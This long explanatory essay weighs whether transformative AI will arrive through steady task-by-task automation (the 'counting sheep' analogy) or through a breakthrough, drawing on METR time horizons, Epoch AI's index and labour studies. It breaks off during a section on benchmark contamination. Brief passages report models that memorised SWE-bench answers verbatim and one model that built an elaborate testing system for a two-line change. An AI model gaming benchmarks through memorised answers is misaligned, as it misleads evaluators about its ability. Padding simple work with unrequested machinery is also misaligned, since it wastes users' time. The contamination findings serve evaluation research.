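# Will steady benchmark gains lead to transformative AI, or is a single breakthrough needed? The "counting sheep" argument

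## The two routes and the sheep analogy

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that affects society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers and forecasters who take the possibility seriously disagree about how it would come about. Some expect a task-by-task route, in which AI keeps automating one task after another and there is no single moment when everything changes. Others expect a breakthrough route. They think that current AI lacks some necessary ability, that larger or better-trained versions of the same systems will lack it too, and that the decisive advance will come from a new discovery.

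The disagreement affects forecasting. AI systems' scores on standard tests have risen for years. Those scores show roughly how much work is left if the task-by-task view is right, but they may be almost no help in predicting when the important change will come if the breakthrough view is right.

### Benchmarks and language models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers or bugs to fix in a program, that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, is a collection of very hard academic questions. Its makers rejected any question that an AI system could already answer, as a University of Sydney (2026) article explains, so the first scores, in early 2025, were low: 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8% for OpenAI's o1. Such low scores rarely last, and a benchmark is saturated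 once the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a discussion among staff of a research institute that tracks AI progress, one speaker says that most benchmarks saturate within months and that very good ones may last a year or two.

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers set these values in two main stages. In the first, the model predicts text. Given the words "the shepherd counted his", it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the real text continues with "sheep", and the model gave that word probability *p*, its penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 0.7 if *p* was one half and about 3 if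 *p* was one in twenty. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from the time of GPT-5's launch in August 2025, puts the training text of leading models at tens of trillions of tokens. The model learns grammar and geography to the extent that they help with prediction, without anyone writing them into the program.

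The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts practice tasks, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters after each success or failure to make successful behaviour more likely. By the same essay's estimate, each attempt yields roughly one bit of information, which is tolerable when an attempt takes a minute but very little when it takes a month. Developers then freeze the parameters and release the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power in initial training, while improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training and from extra computation when the model is used. All of this makes up the current paradigm, the basic way of building AI systems, which is what "present methods" refers to in both arguments.

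### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He defined it only by its consequences, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition requires a lot of judgement, he added more concrete tests, any one of which would be enough. AI would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It would also qualify if it could perform, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages. The third test would be met if a technology built on AI, such as surveillance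 or autonomous weapons, were the main driver of such a transition.

This is a high bar, and Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who come across the definition misunderstand it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, clarify the scale by distinguishing levels of change. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare and international relations but not the economy at large. Electricity reached nearly every part of the economy, but by itself it did not alter the nature of civilisation as farming did, or change the long-run trends in wealth and energy use as the industrial revolution did. AI could have as much impact as electricity and still not meet Karnofsky's definition.

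The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) describes a system, not its effects. It means AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, sets the bar at the median human on most cognitive tasks. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles to test progress towards AGI, rejects the usual view that general intelligence is a broad set of abilities (IEEE Spectrum, *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*). He judges intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

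Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter standard, requiring a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

AI could be transformative without being either of these. Karnofsky gives the example of a system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments. It could speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did and still be poor at many other things. So an argument can hold for transformative AI but not for superintelligence.

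### Counting sheep

The task-by-task view has a homely illustration, which has no traceable author and appears here as a reconstruction. A person has to count the sheep in a fenced field. The field holds a limited number of them. Each count is unremarkable, and the fortieth sheep calls for no insight that the thirty-ninth did not. An onlooker who complains that the counter has made no breakthrough has misunderstood the job, because patience finishes it. The sheep are the tasks that people now do, and to count one is to automate it. (Eliezer Yudkowsky's better-known parable of a shepherd and his pebbles is about something else, the relation between belief and truth.)

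The analogy is appealing partly because it makes a forecast possible. If the field holds *N* sheep, and someone has counted *c* of them and counts *r* an hour, the rest will take (*N* − *c*)/*r* hours. With 1,000 sheep, 400 already counted and a pace of 50 an hour, the rest will take 12 hours.

*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* contains a similar analogy, drawn from writing software. Some large projects have an "aha" moment that makes an intractable problem simple, while others involve grinding away until nothing is left to do. The essay leaves open which of these the path to AGI will resemble, and allows that people may look back from the end for the key insights and find none. It describes the grind as uncomfortable because, without an "aha" moment, the programmer can't be sure the hard part has been solved, and may be like someone who has built something in a workshop that won't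 fit through the door.

Sceptics can use the sheep analogy too. Their first objection is that the flock grows during the count. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay, describes problems whose full size becomes visible only after people have solved part of them. Its main example is self-driving cars. Engineers had to keep a car in its lane before they could find out about windblown rubbish, and had to deal with rubbish before their cars covered enough miles to meet fire crews. Hardly anyone expected people to confuse the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, or a car to drive into wet concrete. According to the essay, the cars were still not ready for general use sixteen years after a promising contest in 2007, despite millions of driverless miles.

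If new sheep come into view at *g* an hour, the remaining time becomes (*N* − *c*)/(*r* − *g*). With 30 new sheep an hour, the rest of the count takes 30 hours instead of 12, and with 50 it never ends. Progress can therefore be rapid while the goal is still distant, which is the thesis of *AI is Racing Forward*, a later essay on the same website.

The list can grow in two ways, though. The hazards of driving were there all along, like sheep hidden behind a hill, and finding them makes the count longer but still possible to finish. If people keep inventing new work as machines take over the old, however, the list may never end, just as a count may never end if new lambs keep being born. The driving example supports only the first kind of growth.

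The sceptic next objects that the counter starts with the nearest sheep, so his early pace overstates how fast he will count the rest. *The AI Progress Paradox* describes similarities among the tasks in a chart of those on which AI had reached human level by 2023, such as handwriting recognition and reading comprehension. A new employee could do any of them in the first five minutes on the job, and none needed extended thought or revision. Winning all four major tennis tournaments is impressive, but nobody expects the winner to win the Tour de France as well. In the sheep analogy, if the next hundred sheep take two hours and each hundred after that takes twice as long as the one before, the remaining 600 take 126 hours, rather than the 12 they would take at a steady pace.

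How well this describes the tests depends on their date. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* notes that by August 2025 AI systems could complete software tasks that take a person about two hours. *Humanity's Last Exam* deliberately looked for distant sheep. Still, benchmarks tend to test work that can be graded. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* contrasts them with attempts to test AI on real work where nobody can neatly specify success or grade it automatically, such as writing a publishable article about a given dataset.

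The deepest objection is that someone can count every sheep without understanding sheep. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) says that the number of problems a system can solve does not measure general intelligence, and that progress towards general intelligence may be discontinuous. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) traces the point to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who used the term "first-step fallacy" for treating every improvement as a step along one continuum that ends in real AI. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. Journalists and companies had described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as first steps towards real AI.

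The monkey analogy is funny but weak as an argument, because it assumes that the tree and the moon lie on different paths, which is the point in dispute. The complaint does count against inferring AGI in Chollet's sense from a long list of solved tasks. It is a much weaker objection to the forecast of transformative AI, because Karnofsky defines transformative AI by what the systems can do to the world. Similarly, a farmer who needs to know how many sheep he owns doesn't need a theory of sheep, though understanding would matter if he had to deal with an animal he had never seen.

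### The task-by-task argument

Stated in full, the argument has four premises.

- P1. Tasks keep falling to continued improvement of present methods.
- P2. Test tasks stand for the real work.
- P3. The list of tasks can be finished.
- P4. A finished or nearly finished list amounts to transformative AI, and later to superintelligence.

P1 extends a trend, and Genewein and colleagues break the growth behind it into factors. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". They attribute the algorithmic share largely to many small changes that add up, which fits the sheep-counter's view, and less to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the 2017 network design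 that language models are built on. But these factors measure inputs, not ability. If each equal gain in ability requires ten times the effective compute of the gain before, a tenfold yearly increase produces a constant yearly gain and no acceleration. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether ability depends on effective compute in this way.

P2 carries the argument from the test to the workplace. Without it the counter may be making excellent progress in the wrong field.

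P3 corresponds to the fence in the sheep analogy. It can fail because people keep creating new tasks, or because some tasks stay with humans for reasons unrelated to what machines can do. *What will remain for people to do* lists comparative advantage, a preference for human service and the wish for human moral judgement. The wording of P4 makes P3 less demanding, since "nearly finished" may be enough. Karnofsky's wage test, for example, sets the threshold at a little over half.

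P4 contains two claims. The claim about transformative AI is nearly true by definition if the list covers most paid work, although Karnofsky's test concerns what systems can do, and an economy can be slow to use a capability. The claim about superintelligence needs a further step, because a finished list of human tasks gives, on its face, a machine that equals people. The usual argument for that step is that developers can copy a trained system along with everything it has learned, run many copies at once and speed them up with more hardware. Genewein and colleagues expect these advantages to grow with computing power, and they think the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks. They also say that measuring general intelligence above the human level with any finite benchmark is an unsolved problem. Past that level there is no list of tasks to complete, so the sheep analogy no longer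 applies.

### The breakthrough argument

The rival argument is shorter.

- B1. Present methods lack a necessary ability that more of the same will not supply.
- B2. One discovery will supply it, in one step.
- B3. Benchmark trends therefore cannot date its arrival.

B1 contradicts P1 only if the missing ability is necessary for P1's goal. A system might automate most office work without a new idea, even if superintelligence requires one. People who accept B1 also have trouble saying what is missing. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* mentions memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight, but concedes that each is debatable and that the answer is unknown. Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether today's paradigm can reach AGI, even with extensions.

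B2 is the boldest premise because it claims both that one discovery will be enough and that its effect will be immediate. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* accepts a strong form of B1 but rejects the first of these claims. It lists six problems, including continual learning and reliability, and argues that language models have made no progress on any of them and that each would need its own solution. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano have debated the second claim at length.

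B3 depends on the other two. If benchmark gains bring the missing ability no closer, we can't extrapolate from them to predict when it will arrive. Genewein and colleagues agree in the case of a paradigm change, and call forecasts beyond one "quite vacuous".

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay from 2026, replies that a new paradigm could arrive soon even if no one can predict when. It uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *a* years has an even chance of lasting another *a* years. The usual formula for the probability that nothing replaces it within *t* years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 50% chance of an equally important successor within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the same probabilities correspond to sixteen years and about five. Someone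 who believes that AGI requires a new paradigm should therefore still allow a 25% chance of that paradigm arriving within three to five years.

The calculation is rough because it rests on a handful of landmarks that the essayist selected. It also estimates the odds of any advance as large as the transformer, whereas B1 requires the particular advance that fills the gap. Still, it shows that needing a discovery doesn't imply there is plenty of time. In a separate reply to B3 itself, the essayist argues that new paradigms have taken over when scaling up the old ones stopped improving results, and that progress then continued from the same point at about the same rate, so a trend can continue even when the methods change.

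### Positions between the two

The two arguments are not exact opposites, and many people in the dispute hold some mixture of them. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk on the view of AI as "normal technology", treats AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution and assumes no sudden jump, but allows that a future discontinuity would upset the framework. *Toward the Starting Line* (2017) argues that the field must first make a leap that nobody knows how to make, and that incremental progress towards AGI begins only afterwards. A commenter under *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI* combines the two routes, and thinks that scaling up existing approaches could plausibly multiply an AI company's research labour by ten, that full automation would probably need new components, and that the accelerated research might find those quickly.

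| Position | Discovery needed? | How the change arrives | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | None assumed | Gradually | *What will be left for us to work on?* |
| Discovery within the trend | Perhaps one as large as the transformer | At about the existing pace | *New Paradigms Won't Save You* |
| Several discoveries | Six problems to solve | One by one, at dates hard to predict | *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* |
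| Leap first | One leap | Suddenly, then by increments | *Toward the Starting Line* |
| Automated research | Probably new components | Steadily, then perhaps fast | Commenter under *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI* |

Only the "leap first" position comes close to accepting both B1 and B2. More than one position can also be true at once. Genewein and colleagues treat scaling, new paradigms, large groups of cooperating AI systems and AI-driven AI research as pathways that may advance together and compound one another. They add that a new paradigm may show its worth only at large scale, after much investment and engineering. Such a discovery could look like one more sheep for its first few years even if it was necessary.

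## How steadily tasks have fallen to AI

P1 is the premise that tasks keep falling to continued improvement of present methods, and ordinary benchmark scores are a poor record of such a trend. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that ranges from history to astronomy, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The scores flattened although the models were still improving. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so an honest score can't go much above 93%. Researchers then move to a harder test, but comparing percentages on the old and new tests doesn't show how much harder the new one is.

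### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

METR, a non-profit organisation in California that evaluates AI systems, avoids this problem by measuring a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. It introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A system's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

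The procedure, as described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has three steps. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system on every task six times. Finally it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones:

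*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b* ln *t*)))

Here *p* is the probability that the system succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*, and *a* and *b* are fitted parameters. The probability is one half when *a* = *b* ln *t*, so the 50% horizon is e^(*a*/*b*). If *b* is fixed, a better system has a higher *a*, which shifts the whole curve towards longer tasks. *b* determines how fast the probability of success drops as tasks get longer.

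Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, shows how success drops as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first estimates, which gave the model an 80% chance of success on tasks lasting 27 minutes and a 50% chance on tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, about eleven times as long.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a system works by itself. AI agents (models equipped with tools and left to act over many steps) usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A system with a 50% success rate may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR found that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third,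 and had mixed results on the rest.

### The record from GPT-4 onwards

METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January 2026 on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The table combines some of those values with later ones.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
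| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth, so their January figures are somewhat high.

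Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the newest update to METR's measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Both figures are third-hand, since Faisal took them from a report in *The Information*.

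The horizon's estimated doubling time depends on the start date and the set of tasks. METR's January fit gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With the older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. All of these fits support P1 up to now, but extrapolating them gives very different dates for future progress.

The measurements are weakest for the longest tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on just five of those, relying on estimates for the others. Once a model solves most of the hardest tasks, few remain to show where its limit lies. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to something like eight or 20 hours. Adding longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least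 $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human times behind the scale come from a very small and biased sample of the researchers' peers. METR acknowledges that its testers also know less about each task than someone who does such work every day, so their times probably overstate what an expert would need. Both problems affect the number of hours more than the trend. If every human time were double what it should be, correcting the times would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew with the length of the task, which is possible for the long tasks whose times METR estimated without timing anyone.

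Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar when reliability is the main weakness of these systems. METR replies that its time horizons at 80% success have grown at a very similar rate to those at 50%. It has no reliable measurements at 99%, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

### From a day to a month

A task that takes a person a month is about 167 working hours, which is 13.9 times the 12 hours of Opus 4.6, or about 3.8 doublings. Counting from February 2026, AI would reach month-long tasks in about 15 months (May 2027) if task length doubles every four months, or in about 27 months (May 2028) if it doubles every seven.

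The starting point matters as much as the rate. Reaching month-long tasks takes 5.1 doublings from five hours, the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, or 20 months at the faster rate. From 66 hours, the top of the interval, it takes 1.3 doublings, or about five months. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was 40 hours when OpenAI released it in September 2026, month-long tasks were 2.1 doublings away, and at 3.6 months per doubling AI would reach them in spring 2027. In April 2026, Lee had assumed a doubling every six or seven months and expected AI to reach week-long tasks only in 2027.

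These dates assume that growth stays exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fits the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It considers an S-curve a poor choice because the data show no slowdown, but notes that the left half of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. A good exponential fit therefore can't rule out a slowdown soon.

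The dates also depend on the assumption that a month-long task is a longer version of a day-long one. METR counts work as one long task only if it can't be split into independent pieces. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, whereas debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another fault, counts as a long task. Few of METR's January tasks were both indivisible and longer than a day.

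### A wider index and a hard mathematics test

METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, while Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, using a formula much like METR's. Each AI system has one number for its capability, *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *k*. The predicted score is 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*))), so a system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch can estimate all these numbers together because many systems have been tested on several of the same benchmarks. It can then place a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

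The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI found that scores grew by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 15 points a year would mean a doubling every four months, which agrees with the faster readings of METR's own series. The index's growth rate changed once, in 2024, and has been fairly constant since. Marcus points out that even Mythos, which exceeded the top of METR's chart, was close to the index's trend.

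Scores on a single hard test can move much more abruptly. FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) say in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that leading models went from about 10% to 25% on it between the start of 2025 and October. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest part, was about 5% when Epoch AI launched that tier in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two Tier 4 scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had corrected faulty problems and reduced the set to 43.

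That leap is compatible with steady progress. If all the problems in a test are about equally hard, a system that improves at a constant rate fails nearly all of them for a long time and then quickly solves most of them. Similarly, in the index formula, when *k* is large, a modest rise in *C* past *D* takes the score from near zero to near 100%.

### Crashing waves and rising tides

The Capabilities Index also bears on whether the sheep in the analogy come one at a time. A single number per system can predict scores in law, coding and mathematics only if the same systems tend to be good at all three, a pattern statisticians call a common factor. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers train each new model on more of everything. Scores in unrelated subjects would therefore rise together over time anyway.

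*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) looks at this question in ordinary work and distinguishes two patterns that automation could follow. In a crashing wave, AI's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, so an improvement in AI mostly affects the tasks near the drop, which AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always completing. In a rising tide, the success rate barely changes with task length, and the same improvement raises it a little for tasks of every length. Workers would be surprised by a crashing wave but would see a rising tide coming, although a tide can also rise quickly.

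The researchers began with 18,786 tasks from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. GPT-4 selected the 11,768 where it judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task, about 150 words long and containing all the information needed. The answers came from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. American workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation each rated five answers to the same example, without being told that AI had written them. An answer succeeded if the worker thought a manager would accept it, unedited, as at least minimally sufficient.

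By July 2026 the survey had collected 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 of the tasks. The median example took a person 2.75 hours, and one in ten took 25 hours or more. Workers accepted 60% of the answers. Acceptance ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the survey covered only the parts of the job that could be done with a written answer.

Success depended only slightly on task length. The researchers estimate that making a task ten times as long lowers the log-odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by 0.27, which would take a 60% success rate down to about 53%. In METR's original data they found a drop of 1.08, which would take 60% down to 34%. They found no statistically clear decline in half of the 22 job families. Newer models improved on older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, which fits the pattern of a rising tide.

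The kind of work probably explains part of the difference from METR. METR's agents have to operate software through many dependent steps, any of which can ruin the result, while the survey required one written answer of at most 700 words. The subject matter alone doesn't explain the gap, because the survey's slope was only 0.29 even in computing and mathematical jobs. Mertens and colleagues tested two other explanations, METR's very short tasks and workers' errors in judging time, and found that neither was large enough to account for the gap.

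Mertens and colleagues found that task length at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's estimates. But because their slope is so flat (0.27), one doubling adds only about two percentage points to a 60% success rate, compared with about eight at METR's slope. They therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates. The failure rate on their tasks halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If this continued, by 2030 models would complete most of the tasks at minimally sufficient quality 88% to 97% of the time, and at superior quality 78% to 91% of the time. Near-perfect results at the quality of an average worker would take until about 2035.

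The researchers call these dates an upper bound on speed, because they expect computing power and algorithms to improve more slowly in future. The survey leaves out work that involves opening files, using other software or going back and forth with colleagues, and it measures what AI can do rather than what firms adopt. Raters saw only the finished text, so a worker may accept a plausible page of analysis and miss a mistake that a week of using it would reveal.

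### What a rising tide does to the count

In the sheep analogy, each animal is either counted or not, and the pace so far gives the date of the last one. That calculation fails if AI progress is a rising tide, with success rates climbing steadily on all tasks at once. In Mertens and colleagues' fitted trend, frontier models up to August 2025 succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about five minutes or less, and almost none of the surveyed tasks were that short. If a task counts as automated at 80% success, then practically no tasks had been counted when grouped by length. On the same trend, practically all of them would be by 2030. Yet someone who divided the remaining tasks by the number counted per year would have predicted that AI would never finish automating them.

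So P1 can be true while the list of tasks AI has fully taken over stays short. This helps defend the task-by-task view against the objection that AI has completely taken over few jobs, but it also means the analogy no longer gives the simple forecast that made it attractive. The predicted date now depends on how much reliability each task needs, and the last few percentage points of reliability take the longest to achieve.

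METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If two areas improve at the same rate and one has a horizon a hundred times shorter, it is 6.6 doublings behind. At four months per doubling, that gap delays AI's progress in the area by a little over two years but does not stop it.

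It is harder to tell how steadily AI is improving at work that depends on judgement. In one task in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports, and models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A zero in the first round of a test gives no trend to extrapolate. Scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4 started almost as low, and it fell to AI in fourteen months, but its answers were checkable. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear.

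### Reasons to expect a bend

The case against P1 is mostly that further progress may require far more computation. Reinforcement learning drove much of the progress after 2024, and the gains it can produce with little computation may be running out. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem at length before it answers), it published charts of accuracy on a mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much computation to answer raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much computation.

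Developers could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the cost of training. If it costs 1% as much as initial training, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the cost of initial training. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times that cost. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached this point. Developers can still let models think for longer, but that raises the cost of every answer, whereas training is paid for once. The argument relies on a few company charts, some without numbers on the cost axis, and assumes that the training method stays as inefficient as it was.

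Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, compares language models to airliners. Airliners had been getting faster for years when Boeing developed the 747 in the 1960s, and the company's main hope was a supersonic successor. Sixty years later, airliners still look much like the 747. Supersonic flight was possible, but halving the time of an Atlantic crossing wasn't worth the expense and the noise. Further improvements in language models could likewise turn out not to be worth the expense. Raffel cites an Epoch AI estimate that training costs grow about fivefold a year, and leaked documents that put OpenAI's training costs at around $10 billion. At that rate, they would reach $1.25 trillion in three years. He also suspects that users gain little from stronger models where current ones are already adequate, citing a model that built an elaborate testing system to change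 two lines of a web page's styling.

The comparison fits tasks that AI already does well, where an improvement makes an existing service slightly faster. It fits less well where AI still fails, because an improvement there replaces paid labour, and a buyer would compare its price with a wage. Raffel also cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which weakens his cost argument. Progress at the frontier could stall for lack of money while tasks already within AI's reach became cheap enough to automate everywhere.

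### How the trend has held up

In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues concluded that developers probably still had clever techniques to find, because that year's gains had come largely without bigger training runs. This only partly answers the worry about reinforcement learning, since that was the main technique they had in mind. Better evidence came over the following year, when METR's horizon went from about five hours to at least 16, and then, on the new tasks, to about a week. Anyone who expected the trend to bend by autumn 2026 was wrong, though a claim about rising costs can be correct for some time before the results show it.

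OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the company's own work. The estimated success rate of its agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. By October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. Their success also varied widely by type of work, with 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Naam, also using OpenAI's data, argues that the length of real tasks that agents could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

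From August to October 2026, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data, in the most direct check on whether the pace of AI progress had changed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises their findings. On the company's own capability index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. It saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data for the next twelve months, but was not confident of this. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

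The result exceeded at least one careful forecast. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If AI caused four fifths of the measured acceleration, its share alone is a speed-up of about 1.7 times. But Anthropic's progress may not represent the field's. Naam attributes much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models to the company catching up with the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the trend has stayed straight because companies kept spending more, and it could still run into the limit Raffel describes.

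## Whether test tasks stand for real work

Even a steady trend in scores supports the task-by-task argument only if P2 holds, and the tasks in tests stand for the work that people are paid to do. Scores can rise without a matching rise in ability if the model saw the test items in training, the grading accepts wrong answers, or developers trained the model for that particular test. Even an accurate score can be a poor guide to a job if test makers choose tasks that are short, self-contained and easy to check.

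### Answers seen in training

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, contains 500 real programming problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the code as it was before the project's programmers fixed it. It passes if its change satisfies hidden tests, which check that the fix works and that nothing else has broken. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

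OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all the models it examined had seen some of the problems and answers in training, which is known as contamination. The projects and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem over 15 turns to find out what they remembered. Given only one problem's identifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the original fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled another fix, along with a programmer's comment, word for word.

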